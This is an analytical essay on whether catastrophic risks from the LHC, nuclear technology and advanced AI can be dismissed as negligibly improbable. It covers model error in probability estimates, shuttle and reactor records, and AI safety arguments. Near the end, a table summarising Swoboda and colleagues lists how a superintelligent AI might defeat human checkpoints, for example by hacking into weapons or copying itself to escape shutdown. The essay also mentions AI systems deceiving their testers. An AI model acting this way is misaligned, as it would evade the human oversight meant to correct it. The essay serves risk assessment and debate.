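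The layers make the case much stronger, because the black holes are dangerous only if every layer fails. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga still thought he had found a way around them, and Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all. Peskin also mentions that his colleagues were planning to spend time in Geneva and that none were moving to Melbourne. This shows that they believed their own arguments, although moving would not have protected them from a black hole that consumed the Earth.

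The LHC started in 2008, and the worst damage Johnson describes is to its own magnets. The old stars are still better evidence of safety than this record, because on the worst assumptions the Earth would take thousands of years to disappear. But the stars will be less useful for judging future machines, because cosmic rays rapidly become rarer as their energy rises. Peskin says we have little experience of collisions above 100 TeV, about seven times the energy the LHC was built for.

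Johnson distrusts how the case for safety developed. Physicists said that colliders could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, then that white dwarfs ruled out the danger, each time with confidence. All five members of CERN's 2008 safety group came from its own theory division. John Ellis, a CERN theorist, later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion". Johnson also describes a magnet that blew apart in a 2007 test because of a simple error that four engineering reviews had missed.

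Ellis's remark is less damaging in context. He meant that every new worry comes back to the cosmic-ray argument, although the simple version of that argument did not cover slippery black holes. Physicists ought to replace weak reasons with better ones, so changing their argument is not a sign of bad faith. But the changes do show that physicists were more confident in 1999 and 2003 than their reasons justified, and that outsiders' worries helped them find a stronger argument.

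### Judges and black holes

Opponents of the LHC sued to stop it. In an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson reports that a judge in Hawaii dismissed one suit, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, in 2008 because the court had no jurisdiction. By the time he wrote, no suit anywhere had led to a ruling on whether the collider was safe. CERN is an intergovernmental organisation with immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France, so its neighbours could not simply sue it there.

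A judge who did reach the question would have had trouble answering it. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses, but independent ones would have been hard to find, because CERN claims that half the world's particle physicists come to it for their research, and many of the others know them. Courts also weigh the harm of stopping a project against the harm of allowing it, and here the possible harm was the loss of everyone on Earth. In a 1946 case about coal mining near a railway, an American appeals court wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that standard would rule out any risk to life, however improbable, including the risk of running the railway.

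Johnson suggests that judges assess the quality of the case for safety instead of calculating a probability. They could ask how well established the theory is, whether the scientific work was careful, and whether the scientists had reasons to want a particular answer. A judge can do much of this without understanding quantum gravity. Evidence of bias doesn't prove that the experiment is dangerous, but it is a reason to seek a second opinion. If a judge treated every particle physicist as biased, there would be no experts left to provide one.

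### Does raising the alarm harm science?

Many physicists thought the debate did harm. In Project Syndicate's *Apocalypse Not Now*, the physicist Tony Rothman complains that scientists had to spend valuable time refuting claims about black holes, and that fighting the lawsuits cost millions of dollars. He thinks these scares distract people from more serious matters, such as securing nuclear power plants and making biological research safer. Journalists had also misread his statement that black holes made at CERN might last long enough "to be taken seriously". He meant as a subject for science, but people took him to mean as a threat.

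Bethe objected to the revived fear of a burning atmosphere for a similar reason. He opposed nuclear war and thought there were plenty of good arguments against it without adding a false one. If campaigners' most frightening claim turns out to be wrong, people may stop listening to their other claims.

These complaints are fair when critics keep repeating a claim after physicists have answered it, but weaker when people ask before an answer exists. Rothman treats the Y2K computer bug as another false alarm, for example, although programmers spent years fixing it. The black-hole scare also produced the work on white dwarfs, which Peskin calls "new and fascinating", and cost very little compared with the collider. Kent adds that careless reassurance damages science too, because people who catch physicists calling a 1 in 10,000 limit comfortable have less reason to believe them next time. Rothman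 suggests an international body to appoint impartial panels to hear such disputes, which is close to what Kent wants.

### Has nature already tested advanced AI?

The cosmic-ray argument is the strongest support for the argument from improbability in any of these cases. It would be very reassuring if a similar argument applied to AI.

One argument that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is that intelligence already exists in nature. Evolution has produced clever animals many times, including crows, octopuses and apes, and none of them has threatened life on Earth. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, some far cleverer than the rest, and nobody has taken over the world by intelligence alone. If a capable mind were enough to cause a catastrophe, we might expect to have seen one by now. AI systems also learn largely from what people have written, so they may resemble the minds we already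 know.

But this record only covers machines up to the human level, and the worry is about machines well beyond it. Relying on it is like relying on a record of fast black holes when the danger comes from slow ones. The one time a species became much more intelligent than all the others, many of the others suffered. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, observes that people have wiped out many species without malice, because it was convenient. A sceptic can reply that this is a single case, and that engineers can try to choose a machine's goals, whereas evolution gave people their appetites.

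Those who think that AI has no natural counterpart can point out that a harmless ingredient may become dangerous in an arrangement that does not occur in nature. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would do nothing. Lithium-7 had been harmless in rocks for billions of years, but nobody could have learned from that how it would behave in a thermonuclear explosion. Human brains may be just as poor a guide to machines that could copy themselves, share what they learn instantly and run much faster than brains do.

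Astronomy provides weaker evidence about the danger of advanced AI than it gave Giddings and Mangano about the danger of colliders. They could rely on white dwarfs because we know that white dwarfs exist and that cosmic rays hit them. We don't know whether anyone else has ever built an advanced AI. If machines built on other planets tended to escape control and spread through their galaxies, astronomers might see the results, and so far they have seen nothing of the kind. But a machine that destroyed its makers and then stayed at home would be invisible from here.

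AI has no natural record, which makes it closer to the atomic bomb than to the colliders. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no record either, but they knew what a fire would need in order to spread, and they could check whether air met that condition even on the most dangerous assumptions. Nobody has a comparable condition for AI, such as a measurable quantity that must exceed 1 before people lose control. Optimists therefore have no proof of safety, and the critics' fear is harder to test than Teller's, which Bethe could examine by calculating how nitrogen nuclei collide.

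## How far can a calculated tiny probability be trusted?

When Hans Bethe said it was "simply impossible" for a bomb to ignite the atmosphere, he was relying on an argument, and any argument may contain a mistake. Likewise, if a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance only if the reasoning is right. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg work out how much difference this makes.

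Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety study gives only P(X|A), the probability of disaster X if the study's argument A is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and the disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is wrong. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's figure. With eight billion people at risk, the expected loss rises from 8 lives to about 8,000. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been wrong.

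Someone who calls a disaster impossible sets P(X|A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, to zero. That still leaves the chance that the argument is wrong and the disaster happens. Allowing for this chance matters much less for larger risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but only raises a 10% risk to 10.001%. Model error is therefore a particular problem for the argument from improbability, which depends on the probability being very small.

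### How often are careful arguments wrong?

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues look at error rates in other work. Journals have retracted about one in 16,000 of the papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. According to one statistical analysis, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, although a life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

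None of these rates directly measures how often a physicist's safety argument fails. Some retractions are for misconduct, rounding errors seldom reverse a conclusion, and a physicist has more time to check a calculation than a nurse does. Ord and colleagues allow for some of these differences and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

Long arguments are also more likely to contain an error. The paper by Dar and two colleagues on strange matter takes about 30 steps to reach its limit of one in 500 million a year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk about the LHC, and Johnson similarly argues that nobody's arguments are anywhere near that reliable.

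An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers might use Newton's theory of gravity. Their model applies the theory to one asteroid, with estimates of its position and speed and a decision about which planets' pull to ignore. The calculation then works out where the asteroid will go. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

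P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

If the argument's three parts are 99.9%, 99% and 99% likely to be right, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed. Analysts often report only the uncertainty about the numbers they put into the model, such as an asteroid's speed, which leaves out most of the ways the argument could be wrong.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because of a flaw in its theory. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's loss of heat, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats the rock. His figure was less than a hundredth of the true age. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

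A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the overall risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if both arguments depend on a theory that has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is at least one in 10,000, and the overall risk is at least about one in 10 million.

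### Two losses in 135 flights

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at about one in 100.

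NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the shuttles flew 135 times in all. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in 1.1 million. If the engineers had been right, it would have been about 39%. NASA's director of shuttle operations said the earlier official estimate was one in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. At that rate, the chance of two or more losses would still have been only about one in 11,000.

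A little doubt about the managers' figure would have improved the risk estimate before the accident. Someone who was 99% sure of that figure, and otherwise believed the engineers, should have put the risk at 0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100, or about one in 9,000. This is still far too low, but it is 11 times the managers' figure.

The managers could also have used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of about one in 50 was fair for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no people, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

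Officials even treated damage as evidence of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three, although the designers had not meant the seals to erode. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a curve fitted to scattered data, some of which were twice the predicted value. Feynman wrote that the main thing wrong with this was believing the answer.

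However, the shuttle is an imperfect test of calculated probabilities because NASA did little calculation. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the agency relied mainly on a qualitative analysis of what could fail and how bad the result would be. The managers were confident in a figure that proved wrong, but we can't infer from their error how wrong a careful calculation is likely to be.

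The engineers may also have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at each stage, and found that it hardly fell over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed its causes. collectSPACE reported NASA's retrospective figures as one in 9 for each of the first nine flights and one in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last without losing a shuttle. But they are also calculations and could be wrong.

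### Reactors on paper and in operation

Nuclear engineers calculate the probability of an accident using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They list the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the estimates. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016), a peer-reviewed study in *Science & Global Security*, compares the results with how often accidents have happened.

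In 1966 General Electric argued that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. It multiplied the yearly failure probabilities of three main subsystems, each of which it expected to fail only once in a hundred years. This multiplication is correct only if the subsystems fail independently. Raju illustrates the problem with the Fukushima plant in Japan, where a tsunami in 2011 disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of exactly 12 failing that year would be about one in 85 billion.

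By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight accidents that melted a significant amount of fuel: two at Saint-Laurent (France), one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald (East Germany), and three at Fukushima. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) gives typical calculated rates for the most common type of reactor, which uses ordinary water. The table compares these rates with those claimed for three newer designs and with Raju's counts.

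| Source of the figure | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year | Accidents in 15,247 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Indian operator, for its Russian-designed reactors | 1 in 10 million | 0.0015 expected |
| Westinghouse, for its AP1000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.008 expected |
| Areva, for its EPR | 1 in 1.4 million | 0.011 expected |
| Typical calculations | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.15 to 1.5 expected |
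| Record, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,541 | 6 |
| Record, counting each Fukushima reactor | 1 in 1,906 | 8 |

Raju puts the probability that the true accident rate is one in 10 million or lower at about 4 in 10^24, using a simple model in which every reactor has the same constant rate. This is itself a calculated tiny probability, so it depends on the model. None of the eight accidents happened at a reactor with one of the three newer designs, and the makers can say that these designs are far safer than older ones. Raju found that allowing for large improvements over time and differences between regions hardly helped to reconcile the makers' figures with the accident record.

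He cannot rule out that one new design is much safer than everything before it, but its makers cannot show this from experience. They would need about 23 million reactor-years without an accident to rule out accident rates above one in 10 million per reactor-year, using the same one-in-ten standard of luck applied earlier to natural extinction.

The more modest calculations fit the accident record better. Sornette and colleagues count only three accidents, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five if each Fukushima reactor counts separately. If the true rate is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would happen about 19% of the time, so the record hardly counts against that figure. At one in 100,000, the chance is about one in 2,000. Sornette and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from so few events.

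To get more data, Sornette and colleagues also examined 99 incidents of all sizes that each killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The chance of a loss of at least S dollars fell in proportion to 1/S^0.7, so losses ten times as large were only about five times as rare. Accidents costing over a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the standard risk curves from the 1970s implied. Sornette and colleagues think the calculations leave out cascades, in which one failure sets off others. Analysts also usually treat each reactor as a single unit cut off from its surroundings, and assume that its operators have a good safety culture.

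American regulators have defended the method. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) describe in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* how critics complained after Fukushima that the calculated accident rates were far below the worldwide record. George Apostolakis, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was concerned that the complaint rested on an "oversimplified analysis". A worldwide average mixes different designs, countries and decades, so it is a poor guide to any one plant. Siu and colleagues add that the commission never decides on calculated risk alone.

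Engineers can use a risk calculation to learn which pump or valve contributes most to the danger, even if the calculated total is badly wrong. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) accept that the method has developed substantially, but they find it weakest when engineers use it to state the overall risk, and they recommend combining it with experience. Anyone arguing that a catastrophe is too improbable to worry about needs that overall figure.

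### The lithium that was supposed to do nothing

The designers of Castle Bravo, a nuclear bomb exploded in 1954, allowed for some uncertainty by predicting a yield of between 4 and 8 megatons, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost double the top of their range.

The bomb was the first American hydrogen bomb to use solid fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says that 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which neutrons turn into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Nielsen explains that the rest, lithium-7, also turned into tritium, far faster than the designers had expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

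Ord and colleagues classify the Castle Bravo error as a failure of the model, since the bomb's designers understood the physics but left out a reaction that mattered. A range of 4 to 8 megatons can cover uncertainty about the reactions in a model, but not a reaction the model omits. Unlike Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, who had assumed the worst about nitrogen, the designers assumed that lithium-7 was harmless. We cannot infer from one famous failure how often physicists make such mistakes, but it shows that experts can make them even when they know the stakes are high.

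### Can the formula make any story look dangerous?

In the worked example, the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if the argument is wrong is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. Only that guess changes in the table. The study's figure stays at one in a billion, and the chance of a flaw stays at one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Overall risk | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
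|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

A crank could exploit the practice of allowing for mistakes in a safety argument. Suppose a man announces that a new radio mast will set the sky on fire, and a physicist writes a refutation that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a mistake. If we assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire when the refutation is mistaken, we get a one-in-a-million risk that the mast will kill everyone. The man can make us add another such estimate tomorrow by inventing a new story.

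But a mistake in the refutation would only take us back to roughly what we believed before we read it. Thousands of radio masts already stand without having burned the sky, so P(X|not A) should be extremely low for the mast. It is much harder to estimate for a machine that does something new.

Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to, and the two risks cancel out. Johnson defends critics of the LHC along the same lines. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed had joked that there was a minuscule chance the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", since quantum mechanics gives almost anything some probability. Johnson answers that the critics had in mind a particular mechanism from published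 physics.

Both replies are right about pencils and dragons, but they require us to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and the formula gives no way to do that. In their own test on the LHC, Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails.

Arguments that a risk is high can also be wrong, and under the same formula, doubt about them lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument gives a technology a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 70% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk is 1% if it is. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 16%. Serious doubt has cut this estimate to about a third, whereas slight doubt multiplied the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand, because an estimate close to zero has far more room to rise than to fall. Anyone making the alarming argument still has to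 show that it deserves even a 30% chance of being sound.

Ord and colleagues also consider that they might be wrong themselves. If there is a 90% chance that people should accept the study's one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should correct it to one in a million, the average is still about one in 10 million.

### When a tiny number deserves trust

Some tiny probabilities are very reliable. As Ord and colleagues note, nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million. The organisers know exactly how the draw works, and each week they can compare the number of winners with the number they expected.

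Nobody can check the probability of a global catastrophe that way, but a model that predicts one may also predict smaller accidents, which people can count. Sornette and colleagues used their 99 incidents for this kind of check. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team argue that the danger is real while another tries to assess it objectively. Johnson prefers simple safety arguments, because each judgement in a long chain of reasoning can introduce more bias.

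The formula is most useful for testing extreme confidence. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10^-20, based on an argument that has only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. For the total to be that low, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong must be below 10^-14, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a machine nobody has built. A number like 10^-20 is therefore very hard to defend if people count the chance of their own mistakes, as Price demands.

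The formula gives someone who estimates the risk at 1% much less reason to revise that estimate. To raise it to about 10%, a critic would have to show something like a 30% chance that the argument is wrong and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it is. That would take evidence about AI itself, because the second number can't be estimated from general error rates in science.

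## Do deliberate efforts to prevent accidents make the danger negligible?

Deliberate effort can lower a risk as well as raise it. Some engineers make AI systems more capable, while others try to ensure that a finished system would not cause a catastrophe. Optimists expect the safety work to succeed because similar work has made many earlier machines safe. A few philosophers have argued that it will instead make the worst AI accidents worse.

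### A century of safer machines

Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that the history of accident prevention gives reason for optimism. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated very high numbers of deaths in factories, homes and transport. As people came to value human life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to identify the causes of death, then changed rules and machines to reduce them. Death rates from all three kinds of accident have since fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Pinker credits a "culture of safety" for this decline. He complains that people who fear AI write as if that culture did not exist and engineers will suddenly hand control of the world to untested machines.

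Flying, for example, became about 39 times safer in half a century. The MIT researcher Arnold Barnett has calculated that airline passengers worldwide had about one chance in 350,000 of dying each time they boarded a plane between 1968 and 1977, and about one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Yann LeCun expects the same of AI. Fortune (2023) reports that he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet then, but engineers eventually made them "incredibly reliable and safe". In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, he said this took decades of careful work. Almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, he argued, but designing a reliable one takes expertise.

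LeCun's comparison with jets is a good answer to people who say nobody will ever make advanced AI safe because nobody knows how to now. An engineer in 1930 could not have explained how to make a jet safe either. But LeCun picked a technology that turned out well. Engineers also spent decades on hydrogen airships, but airlines gave up on them after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. We cannot tell from the jet alone whether AI will turn out like the jet or the airship.

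Even a very successful safety effort can leave a large risk. Suppose that, without any prevention, AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone. An effort as successful as the best of those Pinker describes would cut the risk by 99%, or a factor of 100, to 0.1%, and the expected loss would still be eight million lives. To reach Price's benchmark of one in ten million, engineers would have to cut the original risk by a factor of a million. Ordinary safety engineering can make a danger negligible, but usually only if the danger was fairly small to begin with.

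### When nothing happens

Successful prevention can make a warning seem unfounded. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth. They had some evidence, since countries such as Italy had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. But those countries also used software that programmers elsewhere had repaired. Some of the money was probably wasted, though it is hard to know how much.

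The evidence is better for the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty, in which about two thirds of the ozone disappears by 2065. Because chemists understand the reactions well, we can be confident that the warning was right even though the disaster did not happen.

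The absence of a disaster is therefore weaker evidence that a warning was wrong if people acted on the warning. Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being right, and a real danger would have a 90% chance of causing a disaster if nobody acted but only a 5% chance if people did. If no disaster happens, the chance that the danger was real falls to about 9% if nobody acted, but only to about 49% if people did.

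The Y2K bug and ozone depletion both support the optimists, because people acted on the warnings and prevented the harm in time. But they had advantages they may lack with AI. Programmers knew their exact deadline, and scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to reverse it.

### Who does the worrying?

Russell objects that the culture of safety also produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming. He adds that this culture works only because people look for ways a machine could fail and guard against them. By that description, people who warn about AI are taking part in the culture that Pinker admires.

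Russell slightly overstates Pinker's position. He says Pinker believes the culture of safety will eliminate every serious risk from AI, but Pinker's essay claims only that the pessimists do not take that culture into account. Pinker has a reason to dislike some warnings, because he thinks panic about terrorists with suitcase bombs pushed governments into useless surveillance. But he does not explain how engineers would find a new kind of failure if everyone who suggested one were dismissed as a prophet of doom.

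A similar problem arises if we try to prevent AI disasters by guarding against ordinary human failings, such as carelessness and overconfidence, without studying takeovers by superintelligent machines. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

### Errors that people survive

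The engineers Pinker describes learned from accident statistics, so accidents had to happen before they could learn. TIME's editors made this point in a note on LeCun's remarks about jets, saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that led to today's aviation safety.

The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure until the metal cracked, which showed that repeated pressurisation had weakened the fuselage. Later airliners were much safer as a result.

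Pinker argues that stories about a runaway AI are "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and stupid enough not to test it. But clever people can also test a machine carefully and be misled by the result, as the designers of the Comet airliner were. Before the test, they had subjected the same test section to unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen it, so it survived many times more pressurisations than the two aircraft that broke up.

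Everyone outside the two aircraft survived the mistake, and investigators had time to study it. If the first serious failure of a technology killed everybody, nobody could learn from it, so prevention would have to work the first time. LeCun denies that AI is like this. He told TIME that switching on an untested superintelligence would be as stupid as putting a thousand people in an untested jet and flying it across the Atlantic. If engineers build AI in small steps, small failures will probably come before large ones.

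For trial and error to work, engineers must also be able to learn about large failures from small ones. The Comet flew higher than propeller airliners, with a greater pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air, so years of safe flights in older aircraft had not exposed the weakness. Engineers might likewise learn little about an AI system that can deceive its testers by studying one that cannot. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore a reason to worry, and LeCun's comparison is more convincing the more gradual progress is.

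LeCun also proposes that engineers hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce any output that violates them. He thinks choosing these guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. But people find loopholes in laws, and legislators amend them after seeing what went wrong. Unless the engineers chose the right guardrails at the start, his design would still depend on people surviving the mistakes and correcting them.

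### Five chances to stop

Another argument for optimism is that people will have several opportunities to prevent a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and find versions of it in Pinker's work and in the *Noema* essay by Richards and colleagues. Pinker writes that anyone can imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can switch off, and that the solution is "Don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if a machine were exterminating them and turn it off, though he has since said that AI could be an existential risk if people misuse it.

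Swoboda and colleagues set out five checkpoints and raise doubts about each.

| Where people could intervene | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Before anyone builds a superintelligent AI | People may not recognise the danger, and rival builders may not agree to stop |
| Before people give up control of the resources it needs | It could earn money on financial markets or persuade people to help it |
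| Before the economy is fully automated | It could manipulate the economic and technical systems that already exist |
| Before people give it access to weapons | It could hack its way in |
| After it begins to threaten people, by shutting it down | It could copy itself elsewhere or make itself essential to the power grid |

Swoboda and colleagues think the first checkpoint is the most promising, since the other four require people to outwit a machine that is far better than they are at planning and persuasion. This almost follows from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they use. The argument is less convincing for a machine that is only slightly ahead of people, or one that is brilliant at software but poor at persuasion. Such a machine might fail at one of the later checkpoints, which would give people a warning and some time to respond.

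A sceptic who calls the catastrophe negligible also has to show that people almost certainly would prevent it, but the argument's conclusion is only that they could. If each of the five checkpoints had an independent 90% chance of stopping the danger, all five would fail only once in 100,000 cases. But a single cause can make them all fail. If there is a 5% chance that people will not recognise the danger in time to intervene at any checkpoint, the chance of failure is at least 5%, however many checkpoints are added.

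People might fail to recognise the danger because new AI models have shown abilities that their makers did not predict. Tools for explaining what happens inside a model can also produce plausible but wrong explanations. Swoboda and colleagues therefore expect that people will find it very hard to agree that a particular model is too dangerous.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that safety measures may be worse than useless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk will improve her grip and help her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

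Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we make it safer than if we do not.
4. If we expect an action to make things go worse, we should not do it.

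Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to the seemingly absurd conclusion that we should not make AI safer. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because those precautions do not obviously allow the instruments or the aircraft to become more dangerous.

Safety measures can encourage people to take more risks. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes research linking compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, and compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play. But according to the same paper, the aggressive driving only partly cancelled the protection from the belts, and Pinker's figures show that transport became far safer overall. Even if failures come later, as Premise 3 requires, the conclusion follows only if the extra damage outweighs all the benefits of the safety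 measures.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject premise 1 because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safeguard eventually depends on fallible people or devices. They add that near-perfect safety becomes steadily harder to achieve because it requires ever more precision, whereas causing damage requires none. AI might help improve the safeguards, but its power to protect and its power to harm would fluctuate, and a catastrophe could happen in a single moment when its power to harm was greater.

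Other people would accept that failures will happen and try to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a net could catch an AI powerful enough to end humanity, and they think many such measures would also delay the first failure. They concede that some measures are good at both preventing failures and limiting damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

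The third reply is that the deadliness of the first failure is the wrong measure. The philosophers themselves give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be 15 times as deadly. The philosophers agree that we should save the village, but say AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do. They also suggest that a good safety record could attract investment and make the final disaster happen sooner.

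This answer weakens their own case, because if the final disaster is not certain, safety work might prevent it altogether, as the optimists argued.

An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose AI develops through ten stages and is secure after the tenth. Each stage has some chance of a failure, and the first failure ends development for good. In one version, a failure kills a million people at the first stage, two million at the second and so on. In the other, it kills one person at the first stage and ten times as many at each later stage, reaching a billion at the tenth.

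| Chance of failure at each stage | Chance of any failure | Average stage of a first failure | Expected deaths if damage grows steadily | Expected deaths if damage grows tenfold per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 3.8 | 3.4 million | 31 million |
| 10% | 65% | 4.6 | 3.0 million | 44 million |
| 2% | 18% | 5.3 | 1.0 million | 19 million |

Better safety always delays the first failure, as premise 3 requires. If damage grows tenfold at each stage, halving the chance of failure does more harm than good, because development is much more likely to reach the deadliest stages. But cutting the chance to 2% helps in both versions, because there will probably be no failure at all. Halving the chance would also help if people continued development after each failure, because they would then reach the later stages anyway. The argument therefore applies to partial safety improvements, but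 it fails if safety work is good enough or if small accidents do not stop development.

Premise 2 is also doubtful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the danger from a capable system depends on what people let it do and on the safeguards around it, which greater capability may strengthen. For instance, a system that can find security flaws can help repair them. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that the same system can also exploit them, and that attack may be easier than defence.

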